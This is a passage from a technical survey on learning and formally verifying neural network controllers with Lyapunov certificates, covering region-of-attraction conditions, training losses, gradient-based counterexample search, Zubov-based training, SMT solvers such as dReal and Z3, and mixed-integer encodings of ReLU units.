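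The condition also certifies more of the box, because $S$ may extend to the boundary. The older sublevel set touches the boundary only where $V$ is lowest on it. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the closed loop $x^+ = 0.9x$ in the plane, $V(x) = x^\top x$ and the box $[-1,1]^2$. Every step from the box stays in the box, so the new condition certifies all of it, while the older method certifies only the disc of radius 1, which covers 79% of the box. With the same dynamics, the ball would cover 8% of the box in six dimensions and 0.03% in twelve.

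In the one-dimensional example, the requirement $x^+ \in B$ limits $\rho$. A positive state $x$ moves to $-1.5x$, which stays in the box only if $x \le 4/3$. Since $V(4/3) = 7/3$, the largest possible threshold is $\rho = 7/3$. The left end of the box is below this threshold, with $V(-2) = 2$, and its next state is 1, which is also in the box.

| Method | Threshold | Guaranteed starting states |
|---|---|---|
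| Largest sublevel set inside the box | 2 | $(-2,\ 1.14)$ |
| Threshold inside the condition | $7/3$ | $[-2,\ 1.33)$ |
| True region of attraction | none | the whole line |

No other choice of $V$ could do much better on this box, because every start above $4/3$ leaves the box at the first step. Only a larger box would narrow the remaining gap.

Yang and colleagues trained networks with the code of Wu and colleagues, then applied the new condition to them. It certified a larger region for both a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. Since the networks were the same, the gain came from the condition alone.

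The same argument works for a policy that receives measurements instead of the full state. Yang and colleagues add a second network that estimates the state, and they treat the estimation error as extra state variables. The guaranteed set then specifies both where the system may start and how far off the first estimate may be. They certified such a policy for a pendulum whose motor can produce only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. Including the estimation error raises the pendulum's variables from two to four. They also certified a policy for a quadrotor that measures its surroundings with six lidar rays.

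### Finding the largest threshold

If the condition holds for one $\rho$, it holds for every smaller one, since lowering $\rho$ only makes the first alternative easier to satisfy. Bisection can therefore find the largest threshold that the verifier can prove. Yang and colleagues start from an estimate and multiply it by a fixed factor until verification fails, or divide it until verification succeeds. They then repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest value that passed and the smallest that failed, until the two are close. In the example, starting from 2 with a factor of 1.5, the verifier accepts 2, rejects 3 and 2.5, accepts 2.25 and rejects 2.375, so the search converges towards $7/3$.

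The verifier may fail on a true condition because it ran out of time. The search can then return a threshold smaller than the true maximum, but the result is still sound because that threshold passed verification.

Each test is a full verification run. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* describes a way to avoid repeating these runs in continuous time, where the condition has an upper and a lower threshold. When the verifier finds a counterexample, it moves the nearer threshold just far enough to exclude that state and continues. It doesn't need to recheck the parts of the box it has already verified, because the new condition covers a subset of the states the old one covered.

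### The continuous-time version

A continuous trajectory cannot jump, but it can slide out through a wall of the box at a point where $V$ is still low. The condition $x^+ \in B$ therefore becomes a condition on the direction of motion at the walls. In the form that Li and colleagues give, one chooses two levels $0 < c_1 < c_2$ and proves

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \le -\kappa V(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in B \text{ with } c_1 \le V(x) \le c_2,$$

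$$f(x,\pi(x))\cdot n(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ on the boundary of } B \text{ with } V(x) \le c_2,$$

where $n(x)$ is the direction pointing straight out of the box. On the wall where the first coordinate is at its maximum, for instance, the second line means that this coordinate must not be increasing.

A trajectory that starts in $B$ with $V \le c_2$ cannot leave through the level $V = c_2$, because $V$ is falling there, or through a wall, because its velocity has no outward component there. While $V$ is above $c_1$, it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\kappa t}$, so the trajectory reaches the level $c_1$ within $\ln(c_2/c_1)/\kappa$. With $c_2 = 100\,c_1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$ per second, that is about 46 seconds. The trajectory then stays in the inner set $V \le c_1$, by the same argument.

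The margin $\kappa V$ ensures that trajectories reach the inner set in finite time, because it makes $V$ fall at a rate of at least $\kappa c_1$ until they get there. *Two-Stage Learning* originally required only that $V$ decrease at states strictly above $c_1$, and inferred finite-time arrival from this. But a trajectory could satisfy that requirement while slowing down and approaching the level $c_1$ without ever reaching it.

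### The hole around the equilibrium

The continuous-time condition leaves out the states with $V < c_1$, and many discrete-time methods leave out a small ball or box around the equilibrium, because the decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero there. For $x^+ = 0.9x$ and $V = x^2$, one step lowers $V$ by $0.19x^2$, which is about $2\times10^{-7}$ at $x = 0.001$. Splitting the region more finely does not help, because one piece always contains the equilibrium.

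The violations near the equilibrium may also be real. Liu (2026) points out in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* that a network can approximate a true Lyapunov function and its gradient to within a small error everywhere and still fail near the equilibrium. The error stays roughly constant as the state approaches the equilibrium, while the margin shrinks to zero.

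Wu and colleagues worked out what still holds when verification excludes the box $\|x\|_\infty < \epsilon$, in which every coordinate is smaller than $\epsilon$ in magnitude. Suppose that outside the box $V$ is positive and falls by more than a fixed amount $\zeta$ at each step. A trajectory from the guaranteed set then enters the box after at most about $V(x(0))/\zeta$ steps. It may leave again, because the inequality does not apply inside, but the distance it can move in one step is limited. From then on, $V$ therefore stays below $C\epsilon$, and the trajectory keeps returning to the box. If the policy outputs exactly the right input at the equilibrium, $C$ is essentially the product of the Lipschitz constants of $V$, the dynamics and the policy, which bound how fast each can change. For example, with constants of 5, 1.1 and 10, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 guarantees only $V \le 5.5$. If this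 bound exceeds the threshold $\rho$, the theorem no longer confines the trajectory after it first enters the box.

The excluded box can also take up a much larger share of the guaranteed set than of the region checked. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, Wu and colleagues report that they excluded 0.01% of the region they checked. But the guaranteed set had an average volume of only 0.021, and the excluded box takes up about 8% of that.

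Errors can also go unnoticed because of the hole around the target. For a small aircraft with six state variables, Yang and colleagues found that the code of Wu and colleagues skipped every state in which *any* coordinate was below 0.1, instead of only those in which *all* were. This excluded 47% of the region instead of 0.0001%. After Wu and colleagues fixed the error, Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected code to finish training on the aircraft. *Two-Stage Learning* reports a different error in the code of Chang and colleagues for the path-following vehicle. The vehicle needs a nonzero steering input at the target state, but their policy always output zero there. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and a check that excludes a ball around it cannot detect this.

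Excluding a sublevel set $V \le c_1$ instead of a ball ensures that trajectories that enter the excluded set stay there. It also removes the need for $V$ to be exactly zero at the equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the set lies only near the equilibrium. If $V$ also dips below $c_1$ in a distant part of the box, trajectories may end up there. One therefore has to check separately that $V$ exceeds $c_1$ everywhere except close to the equilibrium.

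The band can be very thin. A trajectory has to cross it to leave the inner set, so a proof on the band shows that the inner set is forward invariant, but not that trajectories converge. For the planar quadrotor, *Two-Stage Learning* verified only the band between $V = 0.2$ and $V = 0.2 + 10^{-5}$, which proved that trajectories starting in the set $V \le 0.2$ never leave it.

Proving invariance alone does not require $V$. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) consider a policy that a vendor has already fixed. They train an invertible network to change the coordinates, then verify that one step maps a chosen box in the new coordinates into itself. This worked on all 45 of their test systems. The one-dimensional example needs no change of coordinates because one step maps $[-2, 4/3]$ into $[-2, 1]$.

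To prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, one has to close the hole with a separate argument. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* derives a neighbourhood in which $V$ must decrease from bounds on the network and the dynamics, and leaves only the remaining states to a numerical check. Liu builds the local argument into the certificate:

$$V(x) = V_0(x)\,e^{G(x)}.$$

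Here $V_0$ is a simpler function that proves stability for the leading terms of the dynamics near the equilibrium, such as a quadratic function for the linear part. $G$ is a network shifted so that it is zero at the equilibrium. When the linear part is stable, Liu bounds the ratio $\dot V / V$ instead of $\dot V$, because the ratio does not shrink to zero near the equilibrium. For example, if $\dot x = -x$ and $V = x^2$, the ratio is $-2$ at every nonzero state. Near the equilibrium, the ratio for $V$ equals the negative value that $V_0$ guarantees plus an error that shrinks with the distance to the equilibrium. If the error is small enough on some ball around the equilibrium, $V$ decreases throughout that ball. A solver then only has to check the rest of the sublevel set and confirm that the set does not touch the walls of the box.

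Liu verified two systems with two state variables in this way. One is a model of two connected power generators, and the other has leading cubic terms with no polynomial Lyapunov function. The method requires those leading terms to be stable on their own. For a third system, with ten state variables, Liu tested about a million random states and found no violation in the proposed set, but has no proof.

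## Training the policy and the certificate

If an engineer already has a trained policy, training only has to find a certificate for it. Otherwise, it has to produce both.

### Fixed and jointly trained policies

Certifying a fixed policy leaves its behaviour unchanged, which is useful when someone has already tuned it for speed or energy use. But the policy may be unstable, or the chosen family of functions may contain no certificate for it, and the learner can't fix either problem. In its experiments on random systems, *VeRecycle* (2025) trains a policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), then searches for a certificate that the policy reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 0.5. If the search fails, it starts over with a new policy trained from a different random seed, up to ten times.

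Reinforcement learning often produces a candidate certificate along with the policy. This is the value function, which estimates the total cost still to come from each state. But training usually discounts later costs, and a discounted value function may rise along a trajectory even when the policy is stable. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, therefore add a trained network to the value function and weaken the decrease condition to

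$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i) < V(x),$$

where $x_i$ is the state after $i$ steps and the nonnegative weights $\sigma_i(x)$ average at least 1. In the one-dimensional example, this condition accepts the plain distance $|x|$ if all the weight is on the second step, because the distance always shrinks over two steps. In return, the verifier has to follow the closed loop through $M$ steps instead of one.

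Training the policy along with the certificate gives the learner more freedom. As *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) explains, joint training steers the search towards policies that have a certificate. But the resulting policy may be worse at its original task, because the Lyapunov inequalities don't reward speed or low energy use. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) starts from an existing policy and penalizes departures from it. Long and colleagues also tried their multi-step condition in joint training, and it led to larger verified regions than the one-step condition.

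### Turning inequalities into a loss

As in the Lyapunov risk of Chang and colleagues, each inequality becomes a penalty on the size of its violation. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, add a margin to the penalty for the decrease condition:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(V(x^+) - V(x) + \delta\big),$$

where $x^+$ is the next state and $\delta \ge 0$ is the margin. Without it, training could stop when $V$ barely decreases at the sampled states, and $V$ might still increase right beside them. A margin extends each sample's reach. If $V(x^+) - V(x)$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, a decrease of $\delta$ at one state rules out an increase within a distance of $\delta/K$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $K = 10$, this distance is 0.001, so the samples still don't cover the box.

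A constant margin $\delta$ also can't hold near the equilibrium, because $V$ cannot fall by $\delta$ where it is already smaller than $\delta$. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, exclude a small ball around the equilibrium. They recommend starting with large margins and reducing them gradually, and they keep a candidate only if it has no violations on the training set with the margins set to zero.

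The loss needs a term that rewards a large guaranteed region, as well as one that penalises violations. Under the threshold condition, the inequalities only have to hold where $V(x) < \rho$, so the learner can avoid violations by shrinking that region. If it multiplies $V$ by 1,000 and leaves $\rho$ unchanged, violations outside a tiny set around the equilibrium no longer add to the loss, but the guaranteed region shrinks to almost nothing.

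Yang and colleagues build their loss from two quantities. The first is $F(x) = V(x^+) - (1-\kappa)V(x)$, which is positive when $V$ does not fall fast enough. The second is $H(x^+)$, the total amount by which the coordinates of the next state lie outside the box $B$. The violation at a state is

$$L(x;\rho) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\min\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(F(x)) + c_0 H(x^+),\ \rho - V(x)\big)\Big).$$

The sum inside the minimum is zero only if $V$ falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box. The minimum is positive only if this sum is positive and $V(x)$ is below $\rho$. So $L$ is zero exactly where the threshold condition holds.

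The minimum also determines how training repairs a violation. In the one-dimensional example, let $V = 1.75x$ for positive $x$, with the box $[-2,2]$, $c_0 = 1$ and a threshold $\rho = 2.5$, which is slightly too high. From $x = 1.35$ the next state is $-2.025$, so $H = 0.025$ and $\rho - V = 0.1375$. Because $H$ is smaller, the gradient changes the policy to keep the next state in the box. From $x = 1.4$ the next state is $-2.1$, so $H = 0.1$ and $\rho - V = 0.05$. Now $\rho - V$ is smaller, so the gradient raises $V$ at $x$ until $x$ is outside the guaranteed region.

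The full loss over a set $D$ of counterexamples is

$$\sum_{x\in D} L(x;\rho) + c_1\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{V(x_i)}{\rho}-1\Big) + c_2\|\theta\|_1 + c_3 L_{\mathrm{obs}}.$$

The second term discourages leaving states out of the region. The $x_i$ are states that the engineer wants in the region, and each contributes a penalty until $V(x_i)$ is no higher than $\rho$. Yang and colleagues choose states at which the Lyapunov function of the linear controller LQR has the same value, because scattered targets could pull the region in conflicting directions. Once the region is reasonably large, they can pick new targets just outside it. The third term keeps the weights small, so the networks change less abruptly and are easier to verify. The last term applies only when a second network estimates the state from measurements. It penalises errors in the predicted next state, and without it training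 can easily diverge.

The algorithm recomputes the threshold in each round rather than training it as a weight. It estimates the minimum of $V$ on the boundary of the box and multiplies this estimate by a fixed factor above 1, which lets the region extend to the boundary. The box starts small and grows during training.

Wei and colleagues use the older kind of region, the largest sublevel set inside the box, so they reward size differently. One term pushes $V$ above a chosen level on the box's boundary, and another reduces the standard deviation of $V$ along it. If $V$ were constant on the boundary and lower everywhere inside, the sublevel set would fill the box.

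### Conditions that hold by construction

The formula for a network can guarantee some of the conditions for all values of its weights. Yang and colleagues write the certificate as

$$V(x) = |\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)| + \big\|(\epsilon I + R^\top R)(x-x^*)\big\|_1,$$

where $\phi$ is an ordinary network, $R$ is a trained matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Both terms are zero at the equilibrium $x^*$. Everywhere else the second is positive, because for any nonzero vector $z$ the number $z^\top(\epsilon I + R^\top R)z = \epsilon\|z\|^2 + \|Rz\|^2$ is positive, so the matrix cannot send $z$ to zero. The verifier then only has to check the decrease of $V$ and whether the next state stays in the box.

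The policy has a similar form,

$$\pi(x) = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\phi_\pi(x)-\phi_\pi(x^*)+u^*,\ u_{\min},\ u_{\max}\big),$$

where clamp cuts off values outside the motor's limits. At $x^*$ the two network terms cancel and the policy outputs $u^*$, the input that holds the system there. Training alone doesn't ensure this. Besides the vehicle policy of Chang and colleagues, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* found the same fault in two published policies by Wang and Fazlyab, which output 0.3733 and $-0.0633$ at targets that need zero input.

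A simpler option is the quadratic $V(x) = (x-x^*)^\top(\epsilon I + R^\top R)(x-x^*)$, which Yang and colleagues found easier to train. They used it for the planar quadrotor, including the version with lidar, so only the policy and the state estimator were neural networks in their largest examples.

### Structured certificate networks

In continuous time, $V$ cannot decrease at a state where $\nabla V(x)$ is zero. A single flat spot away from the equilibrium is therefore enough to invalidate a certificate, and a general network can have many. Polyak–Łojasiewicz networks, or PLNets, avoid them. They have the form

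$$V(x) = \tfrac12\|G(x)-G(x^*)\|^2,$$

where $G$ is a bi-Lipschitz network, meaning that it stretches the distance between any two points by a factor between fixed constants $\mu > 0$ and $\nu$. It follows that $V$ lies between $\tfrac12\mu^2\|x-x^*\|^2$ and $\tfrac12\nu^2\|x-x^*\|^2$. These bounds also limit how elongated a sublevel set can be, since its farthest boundary point is at most $\nu/\mu$ times as far from the equilibrium as its nearest. Input-convex networks are another option. Their sublevel sets are always convex, whereas those of a PLNet need not be.

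Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared these structures on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, with five training runs for each. They first verified a fixed training box, then enlarged it ring by ring without retraining until verification failed. The table gives the average area of the guaranteed region in each case.

| Certificate | Pendulum, training box | Pendulum, enlarged box | Vehicle, training box | Vehicle, enlarged box |
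|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Input-convex network | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Plain network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

The PLNet did best on the pendulum and passed its first verification in all five runs, while the plain network needed 5.4 rounds on average. But the quadratic function beat both the plain and input-convex networks everywhere in the table, and on the enlarged vehicle box it beat the PLNet by more than a factor of two. The pendulum was also an easy case, because its motor could produce about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal.

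Tighter bounds on the PLNet often helped. With $\mu = 0.5$, reducing $\nu$ from 16 to 1 increased the pendulum's region from 232 to 1,511, though with only one run per setting. But bounds that are too tight can prevent the network from representing any valid certificate. The PLNet and the quadratic make the verifier's problem quadratic, which generally takes longer to solve.

A structured policy can also guarantee stability close to the equilibrium. In *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) add a correction to a stabilising linear controller that acts only where the linear controller fails to make $V$ fall fast enough. Near the equilibrium, the correction shrinks with the square of the distance, so the linear part dominates and some neighbourhood is stable for any network weights. For the other states, training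 compares the closed loop with a modified version in which $V$ always decreases at the required rate. Only the modified version is stable by design, so the difference between it and the physical system still has to be verified as small enough. Pauli and Barreau checked this only with a numerical search, which they say is not a formal certificate.

### Finding counterexamples with gradients

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes little compute to search for counterexamples. It starts from random states in the box and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. If a state leaves the box, PGD moves it back to the edge. A graphics processor can run many of these searches at once. Yang and colleagues used only PGD during training and ran the sound verifier once at the end. That final check took 33 seconds for the pendulum, 1.1 hours for the planar quadrotor and 8.9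 hours for the quadrotor with lidar. If every round took 8.9 hours, the 430 rounds that Chang and colleagues needed for a pendulum would take more than five months.

If a PGD search finds no violation, one may still exist, because the search climbs to a nearby peak of the violation and can miss a higher one elsewhere. The violation $L$ above is also zero at every state that satisfies the condition, so a search that starts at such a state has no slope to follow. *Two-Stage Learning* uses an objective that is negative at these states rather than flat at zero, so the search can still move towards a violation.

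Loops differ in how they combine the two kinds of search. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses a sound and complete verifier to find counterexamples in every round, and adds points sampled near each one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use PGD within each round and a sound verifier at its end. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) uses only PGD, for systems whose dynamics depend on a changing but measurable quantity, such as the mass of a rocket burning fuel. Part of its stopping rule is that fewer than 1% of the searches still find a violation. It evaluates the result only empirically, so its regions are estimates without a proof.

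### Why the loop needs a good start

A random policy may make the equilibrium unstable, in which case no Lyapunov function exists for the closed loop. The learner then can't remove the counterexamples by changing $V$ alone, and they accumulate in the training set while the policy is poor. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random weights often fails, even when the structure of $V$ guarantees that it is positive. They first train the policy to imitate LQR, then train $V$ for that policy, and then train both together. Wei and colleagues also start both networks from LQR solutions, and Niloy and colleagues imitate a set of LQR controllers computed for different values of the changing quantity.

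LQR may be a poor starting point for training far from the equilibrium. *Two-Stage Learning* argues that relying on it makes the certified regions too small and new systems hard to set up, and replaces it with a first training stage based on Zubov's theorem.

### A start from Zubov's equation

An ordinary Lyapunov function doesn't show where the region of attraction ends. Zubov's theorem describes a function $W$ that does. It is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and approaches 1 at the region's boundary. With the equilibrium at the origin, one such function is

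$$W(x) = \tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty \|x(t)\|^p\,dt\Big),$$

where $x(t)$ is the trajectory from $x$ and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The integral grows without limit as the start approaches the edge of the region, because the trajectory takes longer and longer to converge or travels farther before it does. Inside the region, $W$ satisfies Zubov's equation,

$$\nabla W(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) = -a\,\big(1+W(x)\big)\big(1-W(x)\big)\,\|x\|^p .$$

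Trajectories of the closed loop $\dot x = -x + x^3$ converge to 0 from every starting point between $-1$ and 1. With $a = 1$ and $p = 2$, the integral is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-x^2)$ and the formula gives $W(x) = x^2/(2-x^2)$, which reaches 1 at $x = \pm1$. The function $x^2$ also proves convergence on this interval, but it reaches 1 at the endpoints only by coincidence, since $5x^2$ is equally valid and reaches 5 there.

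The first stage trains a certificate network with outputs between 0 and 1 to approximate $W$. Its loss penalises errors in Zubov's equation and differences from the integral formula. The method simulates each trajectory for only a short time $T$, rather than until it converges, and uses the network's value at the end state for the rest of the integral. Even $T = 0.01$ seconds helped. Another term trains the policy to make the current certificate decrease, and a boundary term pushes the certificate towards 1 on the surface of a box twice the size of the training box.

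The states where $V \le c$, with $c$ just below 1, serve as a running estimate of the region of attraction. The method uses this estimate to choose training states, because it needs some on both sides of the boundary. Training only on states outside can make the region collapse towards the equilibrium, while training only on states inside does nothing to enlarge it. Random sampling does not provide this mix in higher dimensions. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so almost all random samples would have fallen outside. The method instead uses gradient steps to move one batch of states into the estimated region and another to where $V$ is close to 1.

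The training box grows as well. Periodically, the method simulates trajectories from the estimated region and resizes the box to contain every state visited by those that converge, plus a margin. The second stage is an ordinary counterexample-guided loop with PGD. It adds penalties that keep $V$ nearly unchanged at the equilibrium and on the boundary, so that repairs don't destroy the shape learned in the first stage.

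An ablation on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor tested what each part contributes. With random sampling in place of the two batches, or with the counterexample loop alone, no run passed even a test on simulated trajectories. With the first stage alone, every run passed that test but none passed a PGD search. With the full method, every run on both systems passed the PGD search, and a sound verifier confirmed every cart-pole run. These results show that the loop needs a good start. They don't show whether that start must come from Zubov's equation, because the ablation did not include an LQR start.

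The next table compares the average volume of the resulting regions with the best average among three earlier discrete-time methods: those of Wu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues, who train on guaranteed bounds.

| System | State variables | Best earlier method | Two-stage method | Ratio | Strongest check of the full region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | proof |
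| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | proof |
| Small aircraft | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | 380 | PGD search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | 150,000 | PGD search |
| Quadrotor in 3D | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | – | simulation |

*Two-Stage Learning* summarises the gains as 5 to 150,000 times, although its results include smaller ones, such as 2.3 times for the double integrator, a point mass pushed along a line. Much of the largest gain comes from the growing box. Yang and colleagues used a box with a volume of about 2,700 for the planar quadrotor, so even certifying all of it would have given a region more than 2,000 times smaller than the one in *Two-Stage Learning*. The two largest ratios also involve regions that nobody has formally verified. The strongest evidence of a large improvement is for the cart-pole, where a sound verifier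 confirmed the larger region.

For the 12-variable quadrotor, the first stage consistently produced a working policy, and more than a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region all converged. The second stage could not eliminate all counterexamples. Even after prolonged training on them, longer PGD searches with more restarts often found new ones.

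## Exact checking with SMT solvers and mixed-integer programs

Gradient search cannot prove that a candidate has no counterexamples, so researchers first turned to two kinds of general-purpose solver. An SMT solver decides whether a formula about real numbers has a solution. A mixed-integer solver maximises a quantity under constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Both can check a whole region of states, but each works only with certain dynamics and networks.

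### Asking for a state that breaks the conditions

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula and returns either values that make it true or "unsat", which means that no such values exist. To verify a certificate, one gives the solver the negation of the certificate's conditions, as Chang and colleagues did. If the solver returns "unsat", the conditions hold on the whole region.

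The solver Z3, which Abate and colleagues used, decides polynomial formulas exactly, even on an unbounded region (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026, *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*). But the policy, the dynamics and the certificate must all be polynomial, and the known algorithms need far more computation as formulas grow. Once formulas may contain a sine, no algorithm can decide all of them (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012, *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*). This rules out an exact solver for the pendulum.

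### Pruning and splitting boxes

The solver dReal can handle sines, exponentials and tanh units because it uses interval arithmetic. For a box of states, it computes an interval guaranteed to contain every value a function takes there. If this interval shows that the formula is false on the whole box, dReal discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the check on each part.

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give a small network on which one can follow this by hand:

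$$g(x) = \tanh(2-2x) - 3\tanh(1-x) + \tfrac32 .$$

We want to know whether $g$ becomes negative anywhere between 0 and 10. Since tanh is increasing, $g$ is at least $\tanh(2-2u) - 3\tanh(1-l) + 1.5$ on the interval from $l$ to $u$.

| Interval | Lower bound on $g$ | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| $[1, 10]$ | 0.500 | discard |
| $[0, 1]$ | −0.785 | split |
| $[0.5, 1]$ | 0.114 | discard |
| $[0, 0.5]$ | −0.023 | split |
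| $[0.25, 0.5]$ | 0.356 | discard |
| $[0, 0.25]$ | 0.120 | discard |

The four discarded intervals cover the whole range, so the answer is "unsat". The bound on $[0,1]$ is loose because it combines the first term at $x=1$ with the second term at $x=0$, although both terms depend on the same $x$. The true minimum is 0.179. Shorter intervals reduce this error, but halving every side of a box with $n$ variables produces $2^n$ smaller boxes.

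The solver can often shrink a box without splitting it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the formula is $x = y^2$, with $x$ between 1 and 2 and $y$ between 0 and 4. If $y$ is between 2 and 4, then $y^2$ is at least 4, but $x$ is at most 2. The solver therefore cuts the range of $y$ to $[0,2]$ in one step. Such a step must never remove a solution, so that an "unsat" result is a proof. If a box shrinks below a preset size and the solver still cannot discard it, it stops and reports a possible solution.

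### What "δ-sat" means

Gao and colleagues defined exactly what such a report guarantees. They first turn every inequality into an equation with an extra variable, so that $g(x) \ge 0$ becomes $g(x) - v = 0$ for some $v \ge 0$. The formula is then a combination of equations $f_{ij}(x) = 0$ joined by "and" and "or". For a chosen tolerance $\delta > 0$, its δ-weakening replaces each equation with $|f_{ij}(x)| \le \delta$. The condition $g(x) \ge 0$ thus weakens to $g(x) \ge -\delta$. A solver is δ-complete if it always stops with one of two correct answers:

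- "unsat": the original formula has no solution in the box.
- "δ-sat": the δ-weakening has a solution in the box.

If both statements are true, the solver may give either answer. An "unsat" answer is therefore an exact proof, but a state returned with "δ-sat" may violate the Lyapunov conditions only in their relaxed form.

The tolerance makes the problem decidable. For a single equation $f(x) = 0$ on a bounded box, with $f$ continuous, one can choose a grid so fine that $f$ changes by less than $\delta/4$ between any state and its nearest grid point, then compute $f$ at each grid point with an error below $\delta/8$. If some computed value is smaller than $\delta/2$ in magnitude, the true value there is below $5\delta/8$ in magnitude, and the weakened formula has a solution. If not, $|f|$ is at least $3\delta/8$ at every grid point, so it exceeds $\delta/8$ everywhere, and the original equation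 has no solution. Gao and colleagues show that, for bounded problems with functions such as sine and exponential, the δ-version is NP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as deciding whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied.

False alarms cluster near the equilibrium, where the decrease in $V$ is smaller than any fixed $\delta$. In the earlier example $x^+ = 0.9x$, each step lowers $V = x^2$ by $0.19x^2$. With $\delta = 0.001$, every state within 0.073 of the equilibrium satisfies the weakened formula for a violation, although none is a real violation. Making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller reduces this distance only tenfold, to 0.0073.

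A false alarm cannot produce a false certificate, but it can keep the loop running after the learner has found a valid one. Edwards and colleagues therefore exclude a very small region around the equilibrium when they use dReal, which they don't need to do with Z3. Hu and colleagues also cover the region near the equilibrium, by proving stability inside a small ball from the linearised dynamics and using an interval solver outside it.

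When dReal returns "unsat", it also outputs a logical proof that a separate theorem prover can check, according to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014). In *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) extended δ-completeness to formulas of the form "there exist parameters that are valid at all states". Their solver runs a counterexample-guided loop internally.

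### Fossil

Fossil grew out of the work of Abate and colleagues and implements this kind of loop for general use. The second version, described by Edwards and colleagues, uses Z3 for polynomial problems and dReal for the rest. The tool rounds the network's coefficients before each check because very small ones, around $10^{-8}$, slow the solvers. The solver then verifies the rounded network, so the rounding does not weaken the proof. Fossil adds random points around each counterexample, as Abate and colleagues did, and also follows the gradient from the counterexample to states with larger violations.

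The tool covers seven properties of continuous-time systems: stability, convergence from a chosen set of starting states, safety, and four that combine reaching a goal with avoiding unsafe states. Some of those four also require the system to stay near the goal. When the system must reach a goal, an extra loss term rewards policies that move the state towards the equilibrium. On six such benchmarks, this term raised the success rate from 80% to 97%.

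Edwards and colleagues ran ten trials on each of 26 benchmarks. The average time of successful runs ranged from 0.16 to 52 seconds across benchmarks. The lowest success rate was 50%, on a system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function for the whole plane and whose starting set consisted of two separate pieces.

Nearly all the systems had only two or three state variables, the hidden layers had between 4 and 16 units, and almost all the trained policies were linear. The largest system had eight variables and no policy to train. The tool proved it safe in seven of ten trials, but the certificate's only hidden layer was linear, so the certificate was a linear function plus a constant. On one three-variable benchmark, runs took 39 seconds on average, of which training took 0.03 seconds and the solver nearly all the rest. Chang and colleagues had instead found that training took most of the time.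 Edwards and colleagues expect the solver to be the main obstacle in higher dimensions.

### A ReLU unit as linear inequalities

Mixed-integer programming suits ReLU networks because such a network is linear on each of many pieces. A list of zeros and ones can record which piece applies. Let $\hat z$ be the input to a ReLU unit and $z = \max(0,\hat z)$ its output, and suppose that $\hat z$ lies between known bounds $L < 0$ and $U > 0$. Ledesma Martin and Pauli encode the unit as

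$$\hat z = z - s,\qquad 0 \le z \le U\beta,\qquad 0 \le s \le -L(1-\beta),\qquad \beta \in \{0,1\}.$$

With $L = -3$ and $U = 5$, the inequalities are $0 \le z \le 5\beta$ and $0 \le s \le 3(1-\beta)$. If $\beta = 1$, then $s = 0$ and the output equals the input. If $\beta = 0$, then $z = 0$ and the input is $-s$, which is between $-3$ and 0. For an input of 2, $\beta = 0$ would require $s = -2$, which violates $s \ge 0$. The only solution is $\beta = 1$ and $z = 2$, the correct output.

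The bounds must be correct. If $U$ were set to 1 for a unit whose input can reach 5, the program would exclude every state that produces an input above 1, and the check could pass even though the inequality is false. Wu and colleagues compute the bounds by passing intervals through the network layer by layer. They can't rely on a standard large number because multiplying a valid $V$ by any positive constant gives another valid $V$, so the network's values have no fixed scale. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable.

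### The worst violation as one optimisation

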